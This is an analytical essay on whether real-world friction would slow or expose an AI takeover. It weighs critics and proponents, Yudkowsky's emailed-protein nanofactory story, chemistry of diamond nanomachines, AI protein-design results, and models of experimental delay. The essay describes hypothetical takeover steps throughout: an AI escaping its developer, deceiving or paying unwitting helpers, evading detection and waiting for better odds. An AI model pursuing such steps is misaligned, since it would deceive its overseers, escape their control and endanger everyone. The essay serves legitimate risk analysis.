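# Real-world friction in AI takeover scenarios: the step-by-step objections and the replies

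## The argument from friction and how takeover stories are broken into steps

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of the world's key resources and institutions against human wishes, whether or not people die. Writers who consider this a serious danger often explain it with a takeover story, a concrete narrative of how it could happen, meant to show that it is possible or likely. In a typical story, an AI escapes the control of the company that built it, finds computers to run on, earns money, hires people who do not know who employs them, acquires a weapon and uses it. The AI is often a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, though some stories use systems about as capable as people.

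Many critics doubt that anyone will soon build an AI as capable as takeover stories assume, or that such an AI would seek power. A smaller group grants both points, at least for the sake of argument, but doubts that the AI could get from a data centre to control of the world quickly, or without anyone noticing. These critics split a takeover story into the steps that must succeed and examine each one. The usual steps are inventing a weapon, getting computers, recruiting people, building factories, striking, and surviving afterwards. Surviving requires self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could keep running and multiplying if every human died. At each step these critics expect friction, which is anything that makes the step slower, more expensive or more visible in practice than on paper, such as delays, breakdowns, missing parts, uncooperative people and discovery.

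The term "friction" comes from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," he wrote in *On War* (1832). He gives the example of a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a day's journey before night, four or five leagues on a good road with post-horses. At the last station but one there are no horses, or bad ones. Then come hills, poor roads and darkness, and the traveller is glad to reach any lodging at all. Clausewitz thought that friction alone more or less accounts for the difference between real war and war on paper. An army looks like one machine but consists of individuals, and the least important of them can cause a delay. He also insisted that friction in war occurs everywhere and mixes with chance, whereas in mechanics it is confined to a few points. This is a problem for anyone who breaks a story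 into steps, because the list includes only the obstacles its maker thought of. Clausewitz still believed that a strong will overcomes friction, though it wears down the machine in doing so.

### Delay, dependence and exposure

The word "friction" covers three different objections. The first is delay. Some steps take time that faster thinking cannot shorten, such as the time a cell culture needs to grow or the wait for a test result (the experimental delay). The second is dependence. Some steps need people or supplies that the AI does not control, such as a chip factory, an electricity company or a technician with tacit knowledge (practical know-how that nobody has written down). The third is exposure, which means that somebody can notice a step and stop it.

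Delay alone only postpones a takeover, since an AI without a deadline can wait. Delay protects people when the plot could be discovered in the meantime. If investigators have a 5% chance of uncovering a plot in any given month, a plot that takes a year has about a 46% chance of being discovered. Relying on suppliers and hired workers also adds to the risk of discovery, because suppliers keep records and workers talk.

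### Early statements

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in 2008 that physical work would slow down even a very intelligent AI. His essay *Thinkism*, published on his blog The Technium, was a reply to believers in the Singularity, a predicted burst of technological progress set off by machines that improve themselves. In one of their stories, a new AI solves protein design within hours and receives the parts of a nanomachine by courier two days later. Kelly replied that this confuses intelligence with work, and he called the belief that thought alone can solve problems "thinkism". He argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell can run fast, but somebody has to check the simulation against real cells, whose metabolism can't be sped up.

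That is a good argument against a takeover in a weekend, but a weaker reason to follow Kelly's advice to relax. His main examples are ageing, cancer and nuclear fusion, which are among the hardest research problems, and a takeover might not require solving anything so difficult. He also acknowledged that some experiments take only days and hoped that a super AI would speed up discovery significantly.

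The friction arguments in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on the site Idle Words by the programmer and essayist Maciej Ceglowski, are mainly about how much an AI would depend on others. Ceglowski observed that Stephen Hawking could not have got an unwilling cat into a carrier, despite being far more intelligent than the cat. An AI on a server would similarly have to talk to people to get what it wanted. Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries before they could make microchips again, because the ability to make them is spread across a whole civilisation. Ceglowski also argued that an AI would develop slowly, because it would have to grow up among people, at the pace of human conversation. Much of the rest of the talk is about the psychology of believers in AI risk, which has no bearing on whether they are right. The talk still attracts new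 readers, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarised it in June 2026.

The argument about growing up looks weaker now, because language models learn mostly from recorded text rather than years of live conversation. The cat comparison is also doubtful, because people, unlike cats, understand offers and accept money. The desert island argument is stronger, but it applies only to an AI that has lost its suppliers. An AI that can still place orders with the world's factories would not be in that position until its own attack cut it off from them.

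Two later authors took friction seriously without dismissing the danger. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the case for catastrophe into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). In section 6.3.1 he discusses eleven factors that would affect whether an AI that seeks power gets it, a step he calls "non-trivial". They include all three forms of friction. Improving an AI's abilities can require trial and error that waits on feedback from the world. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, and some research needs laboratories, workers and physical experiments. Science and manufacturing can also require infrastructure large enough to be noticed, and governments, banks and computing centres watch for misuse, perhaps with AI of their own.

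Carlsmith's list also includes the AI's advantages. Copies of one system might coordinate far better than groups of people do. An AI could obtain human labour through payment, promises, persuasion or threats. Carlsmith added that such systems might at some point be able to work openly, with human support or tolerance, and that an AI could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling useful services. Exposure would then offer no protection, because people would already see what the AI was doing and allow it.

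Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, pointed out that even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years. She wrote that expecting a single entity somewhat smarter than a person to produce better weapons is "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand". Most of what a person can do comes from access to a society's knowledge, tools and institutions, and people may decline to give an AI that access. Some of the knowledge is embodied in the factories themselves, and even their owners could not write it down.

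Grace's argument counts against a takeover by one AI, or a few, slightly above human level, but not by very large numbers of them. She accepted that AI systems with the combined ability of a million present-day civilisations probably could take over. She also guessed that AI would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. She concluded that the risk is a reasonable concern, but did not see how to conclude that it was overwhelmingly likely.

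Proponents of takeover stories have three standard replies to these objections. The reply from speed is that an AI thinking many times faster than people would finish the intellectual part of each step before its opponents had agreed on what was happening. The reply from parallel work is that thousands of copies could run tests and pursue plans at the same time, so the waiting times would overlap. The reply from human collaborators is that people who were deceived, paid, threatened or willing would do the physical and institutional work that an AI cannot.

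### Multiplying the steps

Once a takeover story is broken into steps, we can estimate its overall probability by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. If a story has six independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, the chance that all six succeed is 0.7^6, or about 12%. A story can therefore be improbable as a whole even when each step sounds plausible. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, though, and the 70% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured such a figure for any step.

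| Assumption | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One route of six independent steps | 0.7⁶ | 12% |
| Two independent routes of that kind, either of which is enough | 1 − (1 − 0.7⁶)² | 22% |
| Ten such routes | 1 − (1 − 0.7⁶)¹⁰ | 71% |
| One route, with a second try allowed at each step | (1 − 0.3²)⁶ | 57% |
| One route; the AI is equally likely to be strong (95% at each step) or weak (45%) | (0.95⁶ + 0.45⁶) ÷ 2 | 37% |
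| One underlying ability decides all six steps together | 0.7 | 70% |

The main disagreement is over whether the steps are independent. Critics who multiply the chances of each step assume they are, while proponents tend to think that the AI's capability settles most of the steps at once. The strong-or-weak case lies between these views. The average chance at the first step is still 70%, but an AI that has passed it is more likely to be the strong kind, so its chance at the second rises to 79%. The correct procedure is to multiply the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have succeeded. The chances for later steps are hard to estimate because they describe a world where a takeover is already well under way.

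An AI that fails unnoticed loses some time and can try again, but if people notice the failure, they may shut it down for good. Carlsmith makes the related point in a footnote that strategically sophisticated systems are less likely to make attempts that will probably fail. An AI that calculated its chance of success at 12% might wait for better odds. A low estimate for an attempt made today is therefore poor evidence about an attempt made when the AI chooses.

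The method is also easy to abuse. Splitting each of the six steps in two and giving all twelve 70% yields 1.4%, although nothing in the story has changed. Each half should get about 84%, so that the two multiply to the original 70%. The same trick can make continued human control look unlikely, by listing everything that must go right and multiplying the probabilities. Breaking a story into steps is more useful for finding the weakest step than for calculating an overall probability.

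### The critical path

Time needs a different calculation. The critical path of a project is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and it sets the shortest time in which anyone can finish. Take a project with two years of thinking and one year of waiting for results, in alternation. If thought runs 100 times faster, the two years shrink to about a week, the year of waiting stays, and the whole takes 1.02 years in place of three. A hundredfold gain in thinking has made the project about three times as fast. In general, with thinking time T, waiting time W and thought s times faster,

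speed-up = (T + W) ÷ (T/s + W),

and this can never exceed (T + W) ÷ W, which in the example is exactly three. Computer scientists know the same relation as Amdahl's law, for programs of which only a part can run faster.

This example puts Kelly's objection in numbers, and the result depends heavily on the ratio of thinking to waiting. If the same two years of thinking need only one week of waiting, the hundredfold speedup in thinking makes the project about fifty times as fast. Grace sketched a world in which many tasks leave AI little room to improve on human performance. In that world, science becomes very fast only where thinking had been the main bottleneck, which rules out medicine. She offered this only as a possibility, and her own guess was that the room for improvement is large.

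Running tests in parallel can shorten the wait. Twelve one-month tests take a year in sequence but only a month if they all run at once. They must run in sequence if the design of each test depends on the result of the one before. Often only some of the tests depend on earlier results, so the twelve might run in three rounds of four, which takes three months. More laboratories would not reduce the number of rounds, but better thinking might, since a good experimenter chooses more informative tests and abandons dead ends sooner. Waiting time therefore depends partly on intelligence. The two sides mainly disagree about how far it can shrink, and researchers have tried to capture this in a formal model of experimental delay.

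### How often people make the objection

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides a measure of the objection's place in public debate. It covers the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews whose guests have included many of the best-known voices on AI, from its first episode in April 2018 to episode 493 in March 2026. Two language models independently summarised each guest's arguments about AI risk and broke them into reasoning chains, each consisting of a conclusion and the premises that lead to it, including unspoken ones. A third model compared the two versions and settled the final one. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the chains, and both accepted 196 without reservation.

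The models found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues then had the models group the chains on each side by the causal mechanism they relied on. The optimistic side came to 38 mechanisms and 101 chains. Just two of those chains, from two speakers, rest on the claim that physical and infrastructural constraints prevent a fast takeover. Four related mechanisms have one chain each:

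- improving one part of a complex system only creates bottlenecks elsewhere;
- the Earth lacks the energy and materials for a runaway AI;
- AI would die out without human infrastructure;
- bioweapons require real-world expertise that AI cannot supply.

On a generous count, six optimistic chains out of 101 rest on friction. Five more fall under the mechanism that other dangers rank above AI, for which physical constraints are one of several possible reasons. The most common optimistic argument, with ten chains, is that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. In eight chains, the danger is human misuse rather than AI acting by itself, and in six, AI lacks the evolved drives that would make it a threat.

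These counts come from one podcast with one host, and they measure how often guests used an argument, not how good it is. The friction argument may also suit writing better than conversation, since it needs detail about laboratories and supply chains that few guests have at hand. But the pessimistic side lacks this detail too. In the catalogue's condensed version of the most common pessimistic mechanism, which covers 14 chains from 12 speakers, a capable AI with the wrong goals "competes against, overrides, or displaces humanity" in a single last step, with no mention of a laboratory, hired worker or factory.

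## Inventing a weapon: nanomachines ordered by email

One well-known takeover story includes a laboratory and a hired worker. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to write about the dangers of AI, briefly tells it in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In the story, a superintelligence gets access to the internet and emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know the client is an AI to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they assemble into a crude nanofactory, a microscopic machine that builds other things molecule by molecule. The nanofactory builds what Yudkowsky calls "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines of diamond-like material that run on sunlight and copy themselves from the elements in air. They spread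 on high winds, enter people's blood and hide there until a timer goes off.

This story has almost no friction. The deliveries take days, the AI depends on one deceived helper for an afternoon, and nobody learns of the attack until it is over.

Yudkowsky called the story a lower bound on what a sufficiently capable AI could do, not a prediction of what it would do. He thought earlier studies had shown that such machines were physically attainable, and an AI cleverer than he was would presumably find something better. Critics therefore can't dismiss the danger just by pointing out that the details are unlikely. But the story works as a lower bound only if the machines can be built, and built without decades of visible experiments.

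### How long new inventions take

*AGI Ruin* drew a reply within about a week on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people who worry about AI risk write. *Contra EY* (2022) splits the story into four engineering steps:

1. Design proteins that can form a nanofactory.
2. Adapt the design to what commercial suppliers can make.
3. Design self-replicating machines that the nanofactory can build and that can kill everyone.
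4. Send out the orders and carry out the attack.

According to *Contra EY*, Yudkowsky tacitly assumed that an AI could get through these steps without the repeated trial and error that human inventors need. The essay tests this assumption against history. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in only 143 days, and Moderna made the first batch of its Covid vaccine only 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. But these projects built on decades of earlier work, and nobody has built a nanofactory. The essay therefore compares the nanofactory to technologies that had little to build on, most of which took 30 years or more. The right-hand column below adds what else was happening in those years.

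| Technology | Interval in *Contra EY* | What filled much of it |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 27 years, from the Wright brothers' first work to mass production | There were few buyers before the First World War |
| Submarines | 63 years, from the first working model to one that could sink a warship | Navies showed little interest and paid for little development |
| Atomic bomb | 40 years, from Einstein's theory of relativity to Hiroshima | Nobody knew of nuclear fission for the first 33 years |
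| mRNA vaccines | 36 years, from the first synthetic mRNA to mass production | Funding was scarce, and researchers still had to find out how to protect the mRNA and get it into cells |
| LED lighting | At least 30 years, from experiment to commercial lighting | White light needed a bright blue LED, which arrived in the early 1990s |

Only a small part of this time was experimental delay. Most of it passed because few people were working on the problem, nobody was paying for it, or some other technology had to come first. The figure for aircraft is also too high, since factories built tens of thousands of planes between 1914 and 1918, as soon as governments wanted them. One commenter on the essay argued that development time should be counted from when people begin to work on a problem deliberately. By that standard, the atomic bomb took the Manhattan Project about three years. An AI with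 money and a fixed purpose would not be delayed for decades by lack of interest.

Missing ideas are a harder case, because experiments often supply them. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in 1938 when they bombarded uranium with neutrons and unexpectedly found barium. Nobody could have deduced fission from the theory of relativity in 1905. The same commenter pointed out that an AI today would start with far more knowledge than a physicist had then. The question is whether the scientific literature already contains the knowledge needed for a nanofactory or somebody still has to stumble on it in a laboratory.

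*Contra EY* gives a second reason for expecting decades: an AI on a computer that can't move would have to wait for people to do its physical work. It estimates that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead, partly because, it argues, nobody can simply hack a factory into making something new. But people also built the P-80, and that took 143 days. Depending on people adds days or weeks to each task, which would add up to decades only if the project needed a great many tasks in sequence. Whether it would again depends on how much knowledge is missing.

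The essay also cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2018) by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, who found that the research effort behind each improvement in computer chips had risen 18-fold since 1971 while the pace of improvement stayed about the same. The essay concludes that even an AI would need ever more resources. This is weak evidence against a fast AI project, because large numbers of AI systems would add research effort. It does count against a secret project, because research on that scale also needs equipment and materials.

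Yudkowsky responds to the need for trial and error by arguing that a better mind learns more from each trial. *AGI Ruin* mentions the theoretical limit, which is that each bit of information the AI could not already predict can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. A yes-or-no test provides at most one bit, so twenty tests could pick out one design from about a million (2²⁰) if each split the remaining candidates in half. Human researchers fall far short of this, so there is room for improvement. But the calculation assumes that a working design is among the million and that each result is reliable, whereas in a real laboratory a test may fail only because the sample was dirty.

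Yudkowsky himself writes that training an AI through a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would cost too much. He concludes that an AI able to build it must have learned the skill on other problems. Whether skill carries over that far therefore matters to both his story and the critics' reply.

*Contra EY* still predicts that an AI will destroy humanity, but only after spending decades persuading people to let it run supply chains and experiments.

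### What happened when people tried to build with diamond

Examining the technology itself is more informative than relying on historical averages, and a computational physicist who writes as titotal did so a year later. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), titotal found that Yudkowsky had apparently invented the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" in 2021 and that no scientific paper used it. But the idea did have a real research programme behind it. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed in his 1991 thesis that machines could assemble materials molecule by molecule, as a factory assembles parts. In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to try it.

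The collaboration wanted to use mechanosynthesis, which presses molecules together at exact positions, whereas chemists normally mix reactive substances and let the molecules collide at random. It wanted to build with diamond and similar carbon structures because they are strong and stiff. The plan had four stages: make the basic reaction work, use it to assemble complex structures under program control, run many such assemblies in parallel, and build a nanofactory that could copy itself. The team expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

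As far as titotal could tell, all the collaboration's publications were theoretical, including about a dozen peer-reviewed articles. One of these simulated the simplest step, in which a tool tip carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface, sets them down and withdraws. titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing your hand to it, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand away. In the simulation, putting the pair down was easy, because it released about 3 electronvolts, a unit for the energies of single atoms. Pulling the tip away without the pair took about 5 electronvolts, more than it took to tear the pair off again. A tip containing germanium failed to leave the atoms behind in four runs out of five, and one containing silicon failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tip always worked, which titotal found hard to believe. Two tips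 that touched could also fuse, and stray hydrogen could make a tip useless.

Only one experimental group joined the project. Its leader, Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, got involved through a public debate in which he criticised the whole approach. His group began in 2008, spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images of its surface. Without a sharp image, nobody can check whether an atom has landed in the right place. Moriarty told titotal that one problem was the microscope's tip. On silicon, researchers can restore a damaged tip by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so they have to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. The group switched to silicon and got a tiny mechanical switch to work there. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing a single pair of carbon atoms on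 diamond.

When asked about Yudkowsky's story, Moriarty said we are "a long, long, loooong way" from it. IBM researchers had used a microscope to spell out their company's name in xenon atoms 33 years earlier, but nobody had since used that kind of microscope to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure. titotal guessed that a nanofactory of Drexler's kind would take at least another 60 years at the current rate of research, if it is possible at all. Enthusiasts had often been too optimistic. Drexler had suggested 2015 as a rough date, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that the technology would arrive by 2010.

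The 60-year figure assumes that work continues "at the current rate", which was a tiny effort by one group over ten months, with less money than the collaboration wanted. It is therefore weak evidence of how long a large and well-funded project would take, just as the submarine's 63 years are weak evidence of what a determined navy could have done. The experience at Nottingham is better evidence for the critics. The theorists had spent years comparing designs for tool tips, and the work stopped because of a problem with microscope images that they had not planned for. Clausewitz warned of unforeseen obstacles of this kind, and an AI planning from published papers would have been as exposed to them as the theorists were.

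titotal expected AI to speed up this research, but less dramatically than many people think. Accurate simulations of molecules can take days or weeks even on supercomputers, and they rest on approximations that somebody has to check. People also have to order parts, prepare samples and work out what went wrong with the last experiment.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the scenario AI 2027, replied in the comments that titotal should have asked what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. He guessed there was about a 50% chance that "some sort of super powerful nanofactory-like thing" would appear, but only about a 5% chance that it would use diamond-like material. titotal still thought the superintelligences would fail. Both thought it at least 95% likely that some self-replicating machine more impressive than existing microbes is possible in principle, but for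 machines made of diamond-like material, Kokotajlo gave 80% and titotal gave between 0 and 10%. Judging by these numbers, which both men admitted were guesses, they disagreed mostly about how fast the work could go and whether it could stay secret.

titotal argued that an AI working in secret would have to either use human laboratories, at their pace, or get people to build it an automated one first. Kokotajlo answered that he had not assumed secrecy. He imagined the superintelligences in charge of an obedient nation, which might give them a specialised automated laboratory within a year or two. titotal objected that somebody in that nation would tip off the rest of the world, and asked why an AI with such control over people would need nanotechnology. The second objection is serious for the original story, because Yudkowsky introduced nanomachines to explain how an AI with an internet connection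 could gain power, and an AI that commands a nation already has most of that power.

### The dispute over grey goo

One objection from chemistry concerns grey goo, the traditional name for nanomachines that copy themselves without limit. If the objection is correct, more research could not overcome it.

A machine that copies itself from raw materials has to carry out many chemical reactions and prevent many others. It needs catalysts that grip one kind of molecule, change shape and let go. Enzymes do this in living cells, and they can because they are flexible. But at ordinary temperatures everything flexible on that scale shakes violently, so a rigid arm with an enzyme at its end could not put an atom in an exact place. Building with diamond is harder still, because the ingredients that could add carbon to it at low temperature are so reactive that they would destroy enzymes, and they would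 need a high vacuum. A cell-sized machine could hardly maintain a vacuum while it took in material from outside, and without water its moving parts would stick together. There is also no way to remove carbon atoms from diamond at low temperature, so it is hard to see how a machine in a diamond shell could grow and divide. A designer who solves these problems one after another ends up with something very like a bacterium, with enzymes, water and a system for making proteins.

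Defenders of nanomachines answer that the argument allows only one solution to each problem and does not consider several changes at once. For example, a cell brings in energy as molecules, but electricity or mechanical motion could carry energy into a sealed vacuum chamber. Soft biological machines could do the copying, which they do very well (the bacterium *E. coli* can double in 20 minutes in rich nutrients), and hard machines could do only the jobs that biology does badly. This combination is more plausible than a diamond bacterium, but it gives up the part of the scenario in which hard machines copy themselves in the open air.

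Yudkowsky's own argument is about strength. A protein is a long chain that folds into shape, and weak forces, which he compares to static cling, hold the folds together. A designed machine could have strong chemical bonds in every direction, as diamond does, and so could cut through cells and resist the immune system. Evolution has not produced such machines, in his view, because it works through small mutations, and no series of small, useful changes leads from folded proteins to a solid shell or a freely rotating wheel. (The wheel is not the best example, since many bacteria swim with a rotating tail.)

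titotal replied that the comparison with static cling is misleading. The chain itself has strong bonds, and a protein that heat has unfolded will often fold up again as it cools. Flexibility is also what lets enzymes work, and the stiffness of diamond is one reason why attempts to build with it have failed. Both can be right, because Yudkowsky is talking about how strong a finished machine could be and titotal about whether anyone could make it. But a takeover story needs the machine to exist, so the second question matters more here. The chemical objections are good reasons to doubt that diamond machines could live freely like bacteria. They are weaker against every possible design, because nobody has examined every possible design.

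### AlphaFold and AI protein design

Proponents have one very good example of computation replacing experiment. Laboratories once spent months or years working out the three-dimensional shape of a single protein. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins from their sequences nearly as accurately as experiments. Yudkowsky recalled in *AGI Ruin* that critics used to ask how a superintelligence could solve protein folding without computers the size of planets, and noted that "one hears less of this" since AlphaFold 2.

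*Contra EY* answered that AlphaFold predicted only one stable shape for each protein, though real proteins move, and that it could not handle groups of proteins or the small molecules that attach to them. Several of these limits no longer hold, since AlphaFold 3 (2024) predicts how proteins fit together with each other, with DNA and with many small molecules. *Contra EY* also argued, drawing on computer science, that simulating molecules may belong to a class of problems for which no known method stays fast as the problem grows. AlphaFold is a good reason to doubt this argument, because simplified models of protein folding belong to that class too, but a program can be right about most real proteins without solving the worst cases. An AI designing its own proteins would have an easier task still, because it could avoid shapes that are hard to predict.

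AlphaFold still depended on experiments, because DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over some fifty years. Nobody has a comparable collection for nanofactories, so the same method can't simply be applied to them. The protein collection keeps growing through computation. In May 2026 Biohub, an institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released a protein model together with a map of 6.8 billion proteins and 1.1 billion predicted structures. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026), the institute says the system can compress years of protein research into hours or days.

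Designing a new protein that does something useful is harder than predicting the shape of a given one, but AI systems have made progress on this too. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its general-purpose model Claude had designed proteins that bind to chosen targets. *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026) explains that Claude ran a series of specialised design programs rather than working out the physics itself, and that it followed about 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of instructions for running such a project. Claude found working binders for 14 of 15 targets, and between about 22% and 35% of its designs bound. The work took 12,500 hours on high-end AI chips, plus laboratory tests that Horsman estimates cost over $100,000.

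In November OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its GPT-6 models can design the shapes and sequences of proteins with reasoning and ordinary code. The company Onava made and tested the proteins. In the first experiment GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets, while specialised models supplied the sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compared this with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. GPT-6 did much better at changing existing proteins. When it redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound.

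The Japanese site oaoage, in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026), lists 18 successes for one target but only one for another. It also reports that the models are still weak at predicting a whole structure from its sequence, and that binding is only a first stage, before tests of whether a protein is stable, safe and active. In *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, about an earlier project, OpenAI wrote that testing protein models only on computers is often of limited value, because it is unclear whether better scores mean better results in practice.

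Both sides can use the 11% figure. Suppose a device needs ten new proteins, each binding to a different partner, and each design succeeds independently with a probability of 10.9%. If an AI orders one design for each protein and has a helper mix them, it will succeed with probability 0.109¹⁰, about one in four billion. If the AI can pay a laboratory for one round of tests and orders 40 designs for each protein, 400 in all, the chance of finding at least one that binds for every protein is (1 − 0.891⁴⁰)¹⁰, or about 91%.

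The critics are right about the version in which the AI sends an email and everything works at the first attempt. Today's models are far from able to do that, though a superintelligence might. Proponents can reply that one round of tests, not much larger than OpenAI's first experiment, makes an enormous difference, and that the wait is short because the tests run in parallel. But the calculation makes both the one-round plan and the technology look better than they are, because binding is far from the hardest thing a nanofactory's parts would have to do. They would also have to move, work together and build something that no protein has ever built, and nobody knows how many rounds that would take. Still, the results undermine the idea that every new protein needs years of work, and so they undermine any estimate that assumes the pace of past biology.

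### What remains if the nanomachines fail

Proponents often say, correctly, that refuting one weapon does not refute all of them. A commenter on *Contra EY* expected an AI to overwhelm people with many kinds of attack at once, none of them certain to succeed. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky had instead described a single attack that nobody would detect and that would almost certainly work. People could notice and resist a campaign of many uncertain attacks, though they might still lose.

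*Contra EY* considers alternatives such as an engineered virus or a nuclear war that an AI provokes by deception. It argues that either people could already carry out such attacks without AI, or the attacks need new technology and therefore trial and error. The first argument is not very reassuring. A commenter replied that a government determined to kill everyone with existing means would already be alarming, and an AI could be more single-minded than a government. The chemical case against grey goo does not rule out engineered pathogens either, because viruses and bacteria already exist and are not made of diamond.

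But alternatives such as a virus would do less for the AI than Yudkowsky's nanomachines. In his story, the nanomachines kill everyone at once and without warning. They also free the AI from human industry, because they copy themselves from air and sunlight and could go on to build whatever it needed. A virus would spread over weeks, while doctors and governments responded. It also couldn't build or repair anything, so the AI would still need people or machines to maintain its computers and electricity supply.

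## Simulating the wait for experiments

How long it takes to invent a weapon depends largely on how many tests the inventor needs and how long each one takes. Hendrik Luuk, who works in drug research at Pfizer, built a mathematical model and a computer simulation around these two quantities in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). Luuk assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence exists and will misuse its power at once, and asks whether it could cause a catastrophe fast. Luuk defines fast as within minutes to a couple of weeks, and slow as months to years.

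Luuk splits the path to a fast takeover into six conditions:

- T1: A superintelligence exists.
- T2: It either has all the crucial knowledge from the start (T2a) or lacks some of it (T2b).
- T3: If it lacks some, it acquires the rest quickly (T3a) or slowly (T3b).
- T4: It turns this knowledge into control over something that can cause a catastrophe, quickly (T4a) or slowly (T4b).
- T5: Enough knowledge and control together make it able to cause the catastrophe.
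- T6: It misuses this ability quickly (T6a), eventually (T6b) or never (T6c).

If the fast option holds at every link, a fast takeover follows. Luuk describes three routes through the chain. In the "disaster waiting to happen" route, a dangerous system already exists and the AI only has to get past whatever guards it. In the digital route, everything the AI needs to learn and control is on computers. In the physical route, the AI has to invent something new, as in Yudkowsky's story about nanomachines.

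Luuk mainly attacks T3a on the physical route. An AI that lacks crucial knowledge of the physical world has to run experiments, and experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. This is an argument only against speed, because if T3a fails, the AI still gets its knowledge, but months or years later.

### The value of choosing well

Amdahl's law limits the speedup from faster thinking when a project is mostly waiting. But a better scientist also wastes fewer experiments, and Luuk's formula measures that gain.

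Suppose an agent has a pool of untested hypotheses and a share r of them are useful. Luuk represents the agent's intelligence by a number b between 0 and 1. With probability b, the agent picks the best useful hypothesis. With probability 1 − b, it picks at random, and then it hits a useful one with probability r. Its chance of picking a useful hypothesis is therefore

p = b + (1 − b)r,

and it needs 1/p tests on average to reach one. Every test takes the same time, whoever chose it, so the advantage of a smarter agent is its p divided by the other agent's p. Luuk gives a regular agent b = 0.1 and a superintelligence b = 0.9. When a tenth of the hypotheses are useful, the superintelligence has p = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 and the regular agent has p = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, a ratio of about 4.8.

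| Share of hypotheses that are useful | Tests per success, b = 0.9 | Tests per success, b = 0.1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One in two | 1.05 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| One in ten | 1.10 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| One in a hundred | 1.11 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| Almost none | 1.11 | 10 | 9.0 |

As useful hypotheses become rarer, lucky guesses stop helping and the ratio approaches 0.9 ÷ 0.1, so it never exceeds 9.

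The number 9 follows from the assumed values 0.1 and 0.9, neither of which Luuk measured. Against an agent that picks almost entirely at random (b = 0.0009), the same formula allows a thousandfold advantage. More generally, an agent that tests one hypothesis at a time needs at least one test per success. If researchers in some field now need ten tests for each success, perfect judgement would make them at most ten times as fast.

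Some of the best-known optimists about AI expect a gain of about this size. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of research in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) presents his forecast alongside similar ones. So the two sides could agree on a factor of ten and still disagree about the danger. A weapon that would have taken people ten years to develop would take one, which is slow by Luuk's definition but leaves governments little time if they don't know about the project.

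### Six simulated scenarios

In the simulation, the agent faces 100 real hypotheses, or "dimensions", some of which it has already confirmed. Whether another hypothesis is useful depends partly on which others the agent has adopted. In most scenarios the pool also contains duds that never help, up to nine for every real hypothesis. The agent can test some hypotheses only after it has confirmed others. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones. In two scenarios, ten of the hypotheses also require authorization, so testing them takes 20 times as long in the digital domain and 5 times as long in the physical one.

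Luuk ran six scenarios at five levels of intelligence, 100 times each, and measured how long the agents took to make every improvement they could find. The table gives the average times for three of the levels.

| Scenario | Regular (b = 0.1) | Superintelligent (b = 0.9) | Perfect (b = 1) | Advantage, superintelligent over regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
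| Most knowledge in place, many duds | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital with authorizations | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
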